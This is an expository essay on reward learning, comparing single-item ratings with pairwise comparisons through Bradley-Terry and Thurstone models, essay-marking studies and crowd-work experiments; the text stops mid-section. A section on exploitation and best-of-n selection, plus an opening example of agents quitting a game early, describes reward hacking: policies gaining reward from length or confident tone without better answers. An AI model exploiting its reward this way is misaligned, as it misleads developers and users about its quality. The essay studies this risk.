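# Single-item ratings and pairwise comparisons as sources of incoherence in reward learning

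## How human scores and comparisons become a reward

Reward learning uses human judgement to train an AI system when nobody can write its goal as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that measures how well the system has done, and the system changes its behaviour to collect more of it. For many tasks, no programmer knows what reward to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a household robot. They also cite agents that collected a badly chosen reward without doing the task, such as some that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In reward learning, people judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

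The judgements come in two basic forms. In a single-item rating, an annotator (usually a paid worker, sometimes an ordinary user) sees one response and gives it a score or an approval. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses side by side and picks the better one. If the annotator has a fixed sense of how good each response is, the response with the higher score should also win the comparison. When the two forms disagree, at least one of them misrepresents what the annotator values, and a system trained on the faulty one may find ways to raise its reward without improving its responses. Single-item ratings seem more likely to be faulty, because the annotator has no other response to compare against. Whether they are, and whether comparisons avoid the problem, are empirical questions.

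Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps for training a chatbot. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements of its responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. The reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, developers adjust the original language model so that its responses receive higher rewards, and no annotator checks the responses at this stage. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the usual objective for the last step as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.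 The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from the starting model can produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

### Protocols

In the simplest protocol, people score a response on a short scale, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different chatbots' answers are, workers from the recruitment site Prolific rated the overall quality of single responses from 1 to 5, with 25 people rating each response. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button reduces the scale to two options. Lambert gives the example of the Allen Institute for AI's public demo site, where users can mark any response as good or bad with one click.

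The simplest comparison is a choice between two responses. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers to the same question and let them pick one, and Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, also lets them declare a tie. These users are plentiful and cost little, but nobody supervises them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is from how often they pick the stronger model's response. A graded preference also records how strongly a person prefers one response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw responses A and B side by side and answered on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers often discard the grades and train only on which response won.

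Some protocols collect both scores and comparisons from the same annotators. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators a prompt with two responses, had them score each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities, and then had them state a graded preference. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar interface for search answers, in which annotators score each response on qualities such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the candidates. Because annotators gave these scores with the rival response in view, the scores belong with the comparisons, even though they look like single-item ratings. This follows the distinction psychologists draw between joint evaluation, where people judge options side by side, and separate evaluation, where they judge them one at a time.

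Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Developers also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-scored response to a prompt with a lower-scored one. This conversion is harmless only if raters would have put the responses in the same order when comparing them directly.

### The two training losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's output fits one piece of data, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. For ratings the standard choice is squared error:

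loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r(x, y) is the reward model's output, and s is the annotator's rating, normalised to a common scale. For example, on a scale of 1 to 7, subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 turns a score of 5 into 0.67. A developer may also subtract each annotator's average, so that ratings from generous and harsh annotators are comparable. The mean minimises squared error, so a reward model trained this way approximates the average rating that a response of that kind would receive.

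For comparisons most developers start from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 (an older model by Thurstone has a normal curve where this one has a logistic curve). It gives every response a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times in four. Writing each strength as e raised to the power r, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A, turns the probability into

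P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the model scores the two responses equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response two units higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response two units lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest adjustments where the model had the order wrong.

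This formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to both leaves the difference and the loss unchanged, so rewards of 5 and 3 fit the data as well as rewards of 105 and 103. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues put it, pairwise data identify only reward differences. Because both responses answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. Researchers who want to compare reward models therefore have to set the zero point themselves.

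Comparisons don't record the level of quality, so a comparison between two bad answers looks the same in the data as one between two excellent answers. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the less incorrect of the two. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both responses as invalid, and then left those judgements out. Training on ratings with squared error does fix the level, since a prediction of 0.67 refers to a definite point on the annotators' scale. But that level also reflects whatever influenced the ratings, including a lenient mood or a run of poor responses just before. The level makes no difference when a policy only has to choose among answers to one prompt, but it can matter in tasks with many steps, where rewards add up and a learner may gain more reward by repeating a loop of actions.

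### Coherence

Training with either loss produces a model that assigns one number to each response. These numbers are a sensible summary of human judgements only if the judgements are coherent, meaning that, apart from random error, they could all have come from one fixed scale of value. Four conditions follow.

1. Transitivity: an annotator who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.
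2. The same order under either protocol: if A scores 6 and B scores 4 when each appears alone, A wins when they appear together.
3. Independence from what else is on the screen: A beats B whether or not a third, much worse answer appears beside them.
4. Stability over time and between annotators: someone who preferred A on Monday still prefers it on Thursday, and so does a colleague.

In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert traces the single reward number to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, one utility function can represent them. (Their "independence" axiom concerns gambles and differs from the third condition above.) Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms holds in reward learning, because preferences drift, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive when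 the options are complex. These reasons don't establish how often each failure occurs or whether one protocol is more affected than the other.

The second and third conditions tend to fail together, because moving from isolated scores to comparisons changes both the form of the question and the context in which a response is seen. Asking people to score responses side by side helps separate the two effects. If a response's score changes when another response is shown beside it, context is responsible, whereas the form of the question is responsible when side-by-side scores contradict the same person's side-by-side choice.

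Disagreement between annotators needs separate handling. Two people may each have coherent values and still rank the same answers differently, without either making a mistake. No single scale fits both rankings, so a reward model that assigns one number to each response can only represent a compromise between them.

### Random and systematic error

The clause "apart from random error" matters because any judge slips now and then, and slips look like incoherence. In the memory study, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier answers hidden. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of them. A person with entirely fixed preferences could produce this result. If they picked the response they preferred four times in five and slipped otherwise, two independent attempts would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, ignoring the "about the same"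 option. Preferences that really shifted could also produce it, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the participants' preferences changed.

What separates random from systematic error is what happens on averaging. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of panels and juries, uses a standard formula. If k judges each make an error with variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

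σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As the panel grows, the bracket shrinks towards zero if ρ = 0, but it cannot fall below ρ if ρ is positive. For twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9, Arbuzov calculates that the panel removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while its random noise drops to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel's scores are therefore less noisy than a single judge's but almost as biased. The panel does not reduce a bias that every judge holds in full.

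A reward model seldom averages many judgements of one response, but it averages over many similar responses, with much the same result. Slips are unrelated to the text, so they average out with enough data. They are even useful in comparisons, because only the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two responses are. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the fitted gap is 1.10 units, but if all 100 do, the fit pushes the gap up without limit. Reward models tolerate quite a lot of noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated an annotator with a large reward model and added random error until 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons came out differently. The best achievable reward still grew with the amount of data along the same kind of curve, though the curve fitted slightly less well.

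Systematic error is different because it depends on features of the response. If annotators give extra credit for length or a confident tone, the reward model can detect these features and will learn to reward them as if they were quality. More data of the same sort strengthens this learned preference. A feature that can sway the judge but is irrelevant to the stated criterion is called a distractor feature.

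### Why average scores cannot form a cycle

Average ratings cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because numbers have an order. If A averages 5.1, B 4.6 and C 3.9, then A ranks above C. Even random ratings would produce a ranking without cycles. Majority votes over pairs, however, can form a cycle even when each voter is consistent. The absence of cycles in ratings is therefore not a reason to favour them over comparisons.

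Fitting a reward model hides cycles in the same way, whichever loss the developer uses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, and the only sign of the cycle is a loss that does not go down.

Incoherence in ratings has to be detected in other ways. Ratings can conflict with comparisons, as when A has the higher average rating but most people choose B when they see both. The same person may also score the same response differently a second time, and annotators may disagree with each other, though some of this variation is ordinary noise. A discrepancy is stronger evidence of incoherence when it keeps the same direction across many judges and items, for example when long answers regularly do better rated alone than in comparisons.

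### Exploitation and best-of-n selection

A reward model with a learned bias does limited harm while it only scores responses, but the harm grows once something searches for high scores. Exploitation occurs when a policy gains reward from flaws in the judgements without getting better at what the judges were meant to assess. Kaufmann and colleagues list exploitation among the debated risks of the whole method.

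The simplest kind of search is best-of-n selection, which generates n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It leaves the language model unchanged, so the effect of increasing n is easy to see, and researchers often use it to test reward models. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), for example, describes fitting reward models to ratings and to rankings, then using each model to select the best of 64 responses.

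Suppose that all candidate responses are equally accurate, one in ten has a confident tone, and the reward model has learned from annotators' judgments to add one point for that tone. A random response is confident 10% of the time. The highest-reward response is confident 65% of the time when chosen from 10 candidates and 99.5% of the time when chosen from 50. Choosing from 50 candidates instead of taking one at random therefore raises the average reward by about 0.9 points without improving accuracy.

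When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they tend to overestimate its value, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, analyses this general problem. In its example, which the web article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because it is the one with the largest error in the option's favour.

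The overstatement grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution is at most the square root of 2 log n. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. If candidates also differ in quality, selection divides its effect between quality and error in proportion to their variances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 has an expected reward 2.18 above average, half from quality and half from error. For the best of 1,000 the figure is 4.58, again split equally. Under these assumptions, searching more candidates increases the error in the winner's reward, but its expected quality also keeps rising, by half as much as the reward.

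Measurements look worse than that. Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, and ran best-of-n selection against the smaller ones. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. They fitted the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence between the selected responses and the original ones, and for best-of-n that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss, with the peak at d = α/2β. They settled on this form from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then held up to 60,000. Simple noise cannot produce the decline. Their explanation is that hard selection reaches responses unlike those the reward model trained on, where its rules of thumb stop working. If longer answers were better throughout the training data,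 the model may go on rewarding length past the point where it helps, and in related experiments they did see policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

Whether selection eventually lowers true reward depends on which outputs the proxy reward misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes a toy example exactly, for n up to 4,096. When the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as selection settles on one of them. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, selection lowers true reward from the start. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes the outcome to the highest scores in each group. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely, a large enough sample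 will contain a wrong answer that outscores all the right ones, even when the reward model is accurate on nearly every response.

More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only about 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold.

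In both sets of experiments, the labels came from a model. Gao and colleagues' labels contained no mistakes, since the response with the higher gold score always won. Heavy selection can therefore lower true reward even when the judgements are perfectly coherent, because a finite reward model has learned them imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out another source of error, the gap between what annotators mark and what they want. To attribute a case of exploitation to the judgements, an experimenter has to show that the policy gained on the feature that the annotators misjudged.

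## Thurstone's model and its tests in essay marking and crowd work

People give different answers to the same question at different times, so a test of coherence needs a model of how much variation to expect from someone whose values stay fixed. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published such a model for comparisons in 1927. With one addition, it also covers ratings and predicts how ratings and comparisons should differ when judges have consistent values but noisy impressions and different standards. Researchers have tested parts of the model in school essay marking and in experiments where they randomly assigned online workers to score items or compare them.

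### The law of comparative judgement

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. He concludes that the impression of quality a specimen makes on the observer varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. He treats that value as the specimen's position on the scale and the standard deviation of the impressions as a measure of its ambiguity. In each comparison, the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

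The simplest version of the law, which Thurstone calls Case V, assumes that every specimen has the same spread of impressions, σ, and that the impression of one specimen does not influence the impression of the other. Suppose that A sits at position a and B at position b. The difference between the two impressions then averages a − b. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2 × σ. A wins whenever the difference is positive, which for normal distributions happens with probability

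P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. To get from data to positions, one runs the formula backwards:

a − b = √2 × σ × z

where z is the number for which Φ(z) equals the observed win rate. If A wins 76% of the time and σ = 1, then z is 0.71 and the gap is 1.41 × 0.71, or about 1.0. A's typical impression is therefore better than B's by one standard deviation. A gap of zero gives a win rate of 50%, and a gap of two gives 92%.

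Thurstone defines the scale as the spacing that makes one observer's impressions normally distributed, without claiming that impressions are normal by nature. This definition has testable consequences because the same spacing has to work for every specimen in the set. For a group of observers, normality is an assumption, which he considers safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen. A distractor feature that sways only some annotators would split a group in this way.

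The full law drops both of Case V's assumptions. If the spreads are σA and σB and the two impressions have correlation r, the standard deviation of the difference becomes

√(σA² + σB² − 2 × r × σA × σB)

Thurstone describes two opposing influences on r. A judge in a generous mood sees a little more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. He expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, and slight for complex things such as handwriting.

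A judge's mood matters when choosing between ratings and comparisons. Suppose mood accounts for half the variance of an impression, so that r = 0.5 when the judge sees both items in one sitting. With σ = 1 and a gap of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and the better item wins 84% of the time. If the judge instead scores the items on separate days, in unrelated moods, the better item gets the higher score only about 76% of the time, even on a very fine scale. Side-by-side presentation removes the noise that affects both items equally. It also makes the gap harder to interpret, since an analyst who assumed r = 0 would convert the 84% win rate into a gap of 1.41 instead of 1.

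### The logistic version and tests of fit

The Bradley-Terry model keeps this structure but replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, trace the difference to the noise in each impression, which is normal in Thurstone's model. In Bradley-Terry, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side.

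Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry hardly differ for items of similar quality. If we scale both to give a 76% win rate at a quality gap of one, then at a gap of two Thurstone's model gives 92% and Bradley-Terry 91%. But at a gap of four, the weaker item wins about once in 430 comparisons under Thurstone's model and about once in 100 under Bradley-Terry. A careless click in favour of a much worse response is therefore less improbable under Bradley-Terry, and it distorts the fitted scores less.

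Both models give each item one number and assume that win rates depend only on the difference between the two items' numbers. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, built a statistical test of this assumption that works for either curve. They applied it to public votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, which later became Arena. They repeatedly split the votes at random, fitted a model to one half and checked its predictions on the other. They set the threshold so that the test would reject the model in 5% of splits if the votes followed it. The test rejected the model in roughly 10% of splits for groups of up to about nine chatbots, and in about 60% for 21 chatbots.

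Changing the curve does not fix this, since the data also deviated more from Thurstone's model as chatbots were added. The test does not identify the cause of the deviation. Cycles would produce one, and so would a preference for the answer shown first, because Makur and Singh recorded the order of the answers.

Thurstone's model can fit closely even when judges are not responding to quality. In the documentation for a program that fits Thurstone scales, the psychologist William Revelle gives the example of 100 random orderings, for which the program reports a practically perfect fit. Random orderings produce win rates near 50%, and a scale with all the items in nearly the same place predicts those rates. A close fit therefore shows only that the judgements are consistent with a single scale.

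### From impressions to scores

Thurstone's paper covers only comparisons. To extend the model to ratings, we keep the noisy impression and add thresholds, the points at which a judge moves from one score to the next. A 7-point scale has six thresholds, and the score is one plus the number of thresholds the impression exceeds. Judges put their thresholds in different places, so they can give different scores to an item that impresses them equally.

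Suppose for now that there is no noise, with A at 1 and B at 0. Two judges have the same impressions, but each of the lenient judge's thresholds is three units lower than the other judge's.

| Judge | Thresholds | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lenient | −4.5, −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 7 | 6 |

Both judges put A above B. But if the strict judge sees only A and the lenient judge sees only B, A gets 4 and B gets 6. The scores reverse the order the judges agree on, even though neither judge has made a mistake.

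With noise of σ = 1 added back, and ignoring ties from rounding, A scores higher than B only 8% of the time when the strict judge rates A and the lenient judge rates B, and 99.8% of the time when they swap items. With random assignment, the scores put the items in the right order 54% of the time. Either judge, comparing the two items directly, would choose A 76% of the time.

When one judge compares two items, the judge's thresholds do not affect the result because the judge only decides which impression is better. However, the comparison does not record the level of quality. If both items drop by five units, to −4 and −5, A still wins 76% of the comparisons. The lenient judge's scores fall from 7 and 6 to 2 and 1, which records both the drop and the order. The strict judge now gives both items 1, so the scores show that both are poor but no longer show which is better.

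The harm that annotators' different standards do to a reward model depends on how the developer assigns responses to them. If the assignment is random, an annotator's leniency is unrelated to the text and averages out like other noise, though the developer needs more ratings. If lenient annotators get most of the long answers, the reward model will learn to reward length. Subtracting each annotator's average score fixes the example in the table, provided that both judges have rated a similar mix of responses. If an annotator received only good responses, subtraction would wrongly pull their scores down to average. Subtraction also doesn't correct uneven thresholds, such as those of an annotator who gives almost only 1s and 7s.

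Under this model, comparison corrects for differences in judges' standards but not for distractor features that bias their impressions. If a confident tone adds 1 to every judge's impression of B, then A and B come out equal whether the judges rate or compare them.

The model also predicts that if the spreads are equal and each item makes the same impression alone as it does beside another, a single judge's average scores will put two items in the same order as that judge's comparisons. A judge who reliably rated B higher alone but chose A when the two were side by side would violate this prediction, and neither noise nor strictness could explain it.

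### School essays

Exam boards have long had to deal with strict and lenient markers. Pollitt and Murray brought a method based on Thurstone's law into educational assessment in 1995 (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017, *Scale Separation Reliability*). In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of student work. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their choices then gives each piece a score. Judges do not need to see every pair, because comparing each piece with a few others connects it to the whole set.

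The method also suits qualities that have no natural unit. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, cite a study in which 142 Brazilian legislators saw pairs of ministries and chose the one their party would prefer to hold in a coalition government. Their choices produced a scale of each ministry's value to the parties.

Researchers usually judge these scales by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences instead of error. The most common measure is scale separation reliability:

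reliability = (V − E) / V

Here V is the variance of the fitted scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a standard error of 0.9, the reliability is (4 − 0.81) / 4, or 0.80. A more transparent alternative is to divide the judges at random into two groups, fit a separate set of scores to each group's choices, and correlate the two sets. Researchers typically repeat the split 100 or 1,000 times and average the correlations. This average understates the reliability of the full scale, because each group made only half the comparisons.

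Verhavert and colleagues checked the formula against the split groups in 27 datasets, most of them from schools and universities. The average dataset had 51 pieces of work, 28 judges and 27 comparisons per piece. Reliability averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.62 to 0.93, and it predicted well how closely two halves of a panel agreed.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, while 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 100 essays need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. Reliability was more likely to reach a plateau, after which further comparisons added little, when the judges were experts or fellow students than when they were novices.

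Kinnear and colleagues went beyond education and reanalysed 101 datasets from several disciplines. They conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also find that scale separation reliability can stand in for agreement between independent groups of judges, but recommend a minimum of 0.8 rather than the customary 0.7.

Supporters of comparative judgement, Pollitt among them, have set reliabilities above 0.93 against 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking. This contrast favours comparison unfairly if each essay gets one conventional mark but takes part in dozens of comparisons by different people. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k independent marks, each with reliability r, as

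k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one mark has a reliability of 0.65, the average of two marks has a reliability of 0.79 and the average of four has 0.88. Much of the advantage could therefore come from using more judges rather than from the form of the question.

Reliability is also higher when the work being judged is more varied, as the review *Comparative judgement in education research* points out. The formula for scale separation reliability shows why. If the standard error stays at 0.9 while the standard deviation of the scores shrinks from 2 to 1.2, the reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.44. Annotators in reward learning often compare two answers by the same chatbot to the same prompt, and these may be much closer in quality than the essays of strong and weak students, so a reliability of 0.80 for essays does not imply the same for chatbot answers.

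Agreement between judges also does not establish that they are right, since they may share a bias, such as a liking for neat handwriting. The essay studies show that comparisons can produce a stable scale, but not that the scale measures the intended quality.

### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Comparing two essays of similar quality gives a more precise estimate of the gap between their scores than comparing an excellent essay with a hopeless one. With 100 judgements of a pair and σ = 1, Thurstone's formulas give the estimated gap a standard error of 0.18 when the win rate is 55%, but 0.53 when it is 99%. Adaptive comparative judgement uses the results so far to choose the next pairs, so that each essay is mostly compared with others that have similar provisional scores.

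The reported reliabilities were very high. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays this way, with a reliability of 0.97.

Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, objected that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability. The simulations in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* produced reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

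Luck in the early rounds can produce this effect. An essay that wins its first comparisons by chance moves up the scale, and the algorithm then pairs it with others that have moved up. It wins about half of these comparisons, as a strong essay would, so its score stays high. It seldom meets the essays that moved down, so it has few chances to lose to them and have its score corrected. The spread of scores, V, therefore stays large even when the essays do not differ in quality, and the formula gives a high reliability.

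Bramley and Vitello then tried both kinds of pairing on real scripts from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separate groups of examiners judged the same 150 English essays, one using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. The adaptive scores had a reported reliability of 0.97. For a subset of the essays, the researchers also collected comparisons of every possible pair, which let them measure how much adaptive pairing had inflated that figure. The corrected reliability was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. But the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with outside variables, so the extra reliability did not make the adaptive scores more valid.

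Supporters of adaptive comparative judgement have conceded part of this. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* accepts that the adaptive part of the algorithm had a problem under certain conditions, and compares it to the early flaws of other inventions, such as the jet engine. Supporters also argue that adaptive pairing reduces the number of comparisons needed. The corrected figure of 0.84 is compatible with some real saving, but it is hard to compare with the 0.72 because different examiners produced the two figures. Kinnear and colleagues report that many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing.

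The objection does not apply to random pairing. According to Kinnear and colleagues, the datasets behind the 2017 average of 0.80 did not use adaptive pairs. The objection would apply to a developer who used current reward scores to choose pairs for annotation and then treated the wide spread of those scores as evidence of reliability.

### Crowd workers who score or compare

The essay studies leave open whether comparisons are better than scores for the same amount of work. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, which reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers to either score or compare the same items, and paid each worker 20 cents.

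Five of the seven tasks had correct answers. Workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the pitch of piano notes. In the other two, workers gave opinions on advertising taglines for a product and on the relevance of images to the search query "Internet". In the scoring version, workers gave every item a number. In the comparison version, they saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value.

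Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, but no one can recover the scores from the comparison. This is a reason to collect scores only if a comparison derived from them is as accurate as one the worker makes directly. The experiments tested whether it is. The researchers took each scoring worker's answers to consecutive questions, noted which was higher, and counted how often the order was wrong, with a tie as half an error. For the two opinion tasks, they counted how often workers disagreed with one another.

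Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give revised results, with the median time that workers took for the whole task:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
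| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Image relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks. The advantage is clear for circles and piano notes, which workers judge by direct perception. In the other four it is at most four points, and with about 50 workers in each group, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. For taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's prose, scoring produced slightly fewer errors. The error rate is harder to interpret for the opinion tasks, since workers with different tastes disagree even if none of them makes a mistake.

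Differences in strictness between workers do not explain the excess errors in scoring, because Shah and colleagues compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores, so any constant strictness cancels out. They suggest that people compare two things without first giving each a number, and that producing the numbers adds noise. The workers who gave scores rated a series of items in one task, so they had other items in mind for reference. Annotators who see a single response might do worse.

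Workers finished the comparison version in 44% to 73% of the time that scoring took. Part of the saving comes from the design. If each item appeared in one pair, workers who compared gave half as many answers as those who scored, and spent about the same time or longer on each answer.

### When comparisons give better estimates

A low error rate per judgement does not settle which protocol estimates quality better, because a score can carry more information than a choice between two options. Shah and colleagues analysed this with two models. In the scoring model, each score equals the item's true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σs. In the comparison model, which is Thurstone's, the judge sees the difference in quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σc, and reports only which item seems better. (If the two impressions are independent, each with spread σ, then σc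 is √2 × σ.) Suppose that a developer spreads n judgements evenly over d items. The average squared error of the estimates is then

scores: σs² × d/n

comparisons: K × σc² × d/n

where K depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, and both grow at the same rate with the number of items. The choice of protocol therefore depends on the noise alone, and comparisons are better when K × σc² is smaller than σs².

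Shah and colleagues could only give limits for K, and these are very wide. If all qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σc = 1, their 2014 formulas put K between 0.00002 and 10,000. With limits this wide, a developer could be certain that comparisons are better only if scores were about 100 times as noisy as comparisons. Shah and colleagues advise trying both protocols on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. That works for distances between cities, but developers rarely have known answers for open-ended chatbot responses.

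When the items are close in quality relative to the noise, a judgement of which item is better carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of the difference, and K is about π/4, or 0.79, for a large set of items. If impressions are equally noisy under both protocols and independent of each other, σc² is twice σs². Comparisons then have 1.57 times the squared error of the same number of scores, so scores are the better choice.

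Comparisons do better than single-item ratings when σc is below about 1.13 × σs. In the earlier example of a judge's mood, this happens when mood accounts for more than about 36% of the variance of an impression. These figures hold for finely graded scores and judges who all use the same thresholds. Coarse scales and differences in strictness both make comparisons relatively better.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of the estimates in the three tasks whose design allowed it. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, estimated every item's value from their answers, and measured the average squared error against the true values. The error was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores for spelling mistakes, 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.168 and 0.330 for distances. They also calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the estimated order is perfect and 0 when it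 is no better than chance. Comparisons had the higher tau in all three tasks: 0.277 against 0.129 for spelling mistakes, 0.513 against 0.304 for piano notes, and 0.547 against 0.085 for distances.

There is reason to doubt the distance result, which looks like the strongest. The 2014 paper gave the raw error for scored distances as 46%. Shah and colleagues lowered this to 20% in 2015, but the estimates based on five workers stayed the same. Tau equals one minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of the pairs were wrong. If each worker gets only 20% wrong, their combined answers should have far fewer errors than that, unless a few workers with extreme numbers dominate the average.

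In the other two tasks, comparisons ordered the items better but did not clearly reduce the squared error. The difference for piano notes, 0.064, is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.3 across draws of workers.

### Scores from judges with unknown standards

Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah showed in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) that reducing each judge's scores to a ranking of the items discards usable information, even when nobody knows how strict each judge is and however badly the judges' scales differ.

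Their basic case has two items and two judges, and each judge scores one item, assigned at random. Each judge gives better items higher scores, but an adversary may otherwise choose the two scales. A judge who has seen only one item can't rank the two, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better, and is right half the time.

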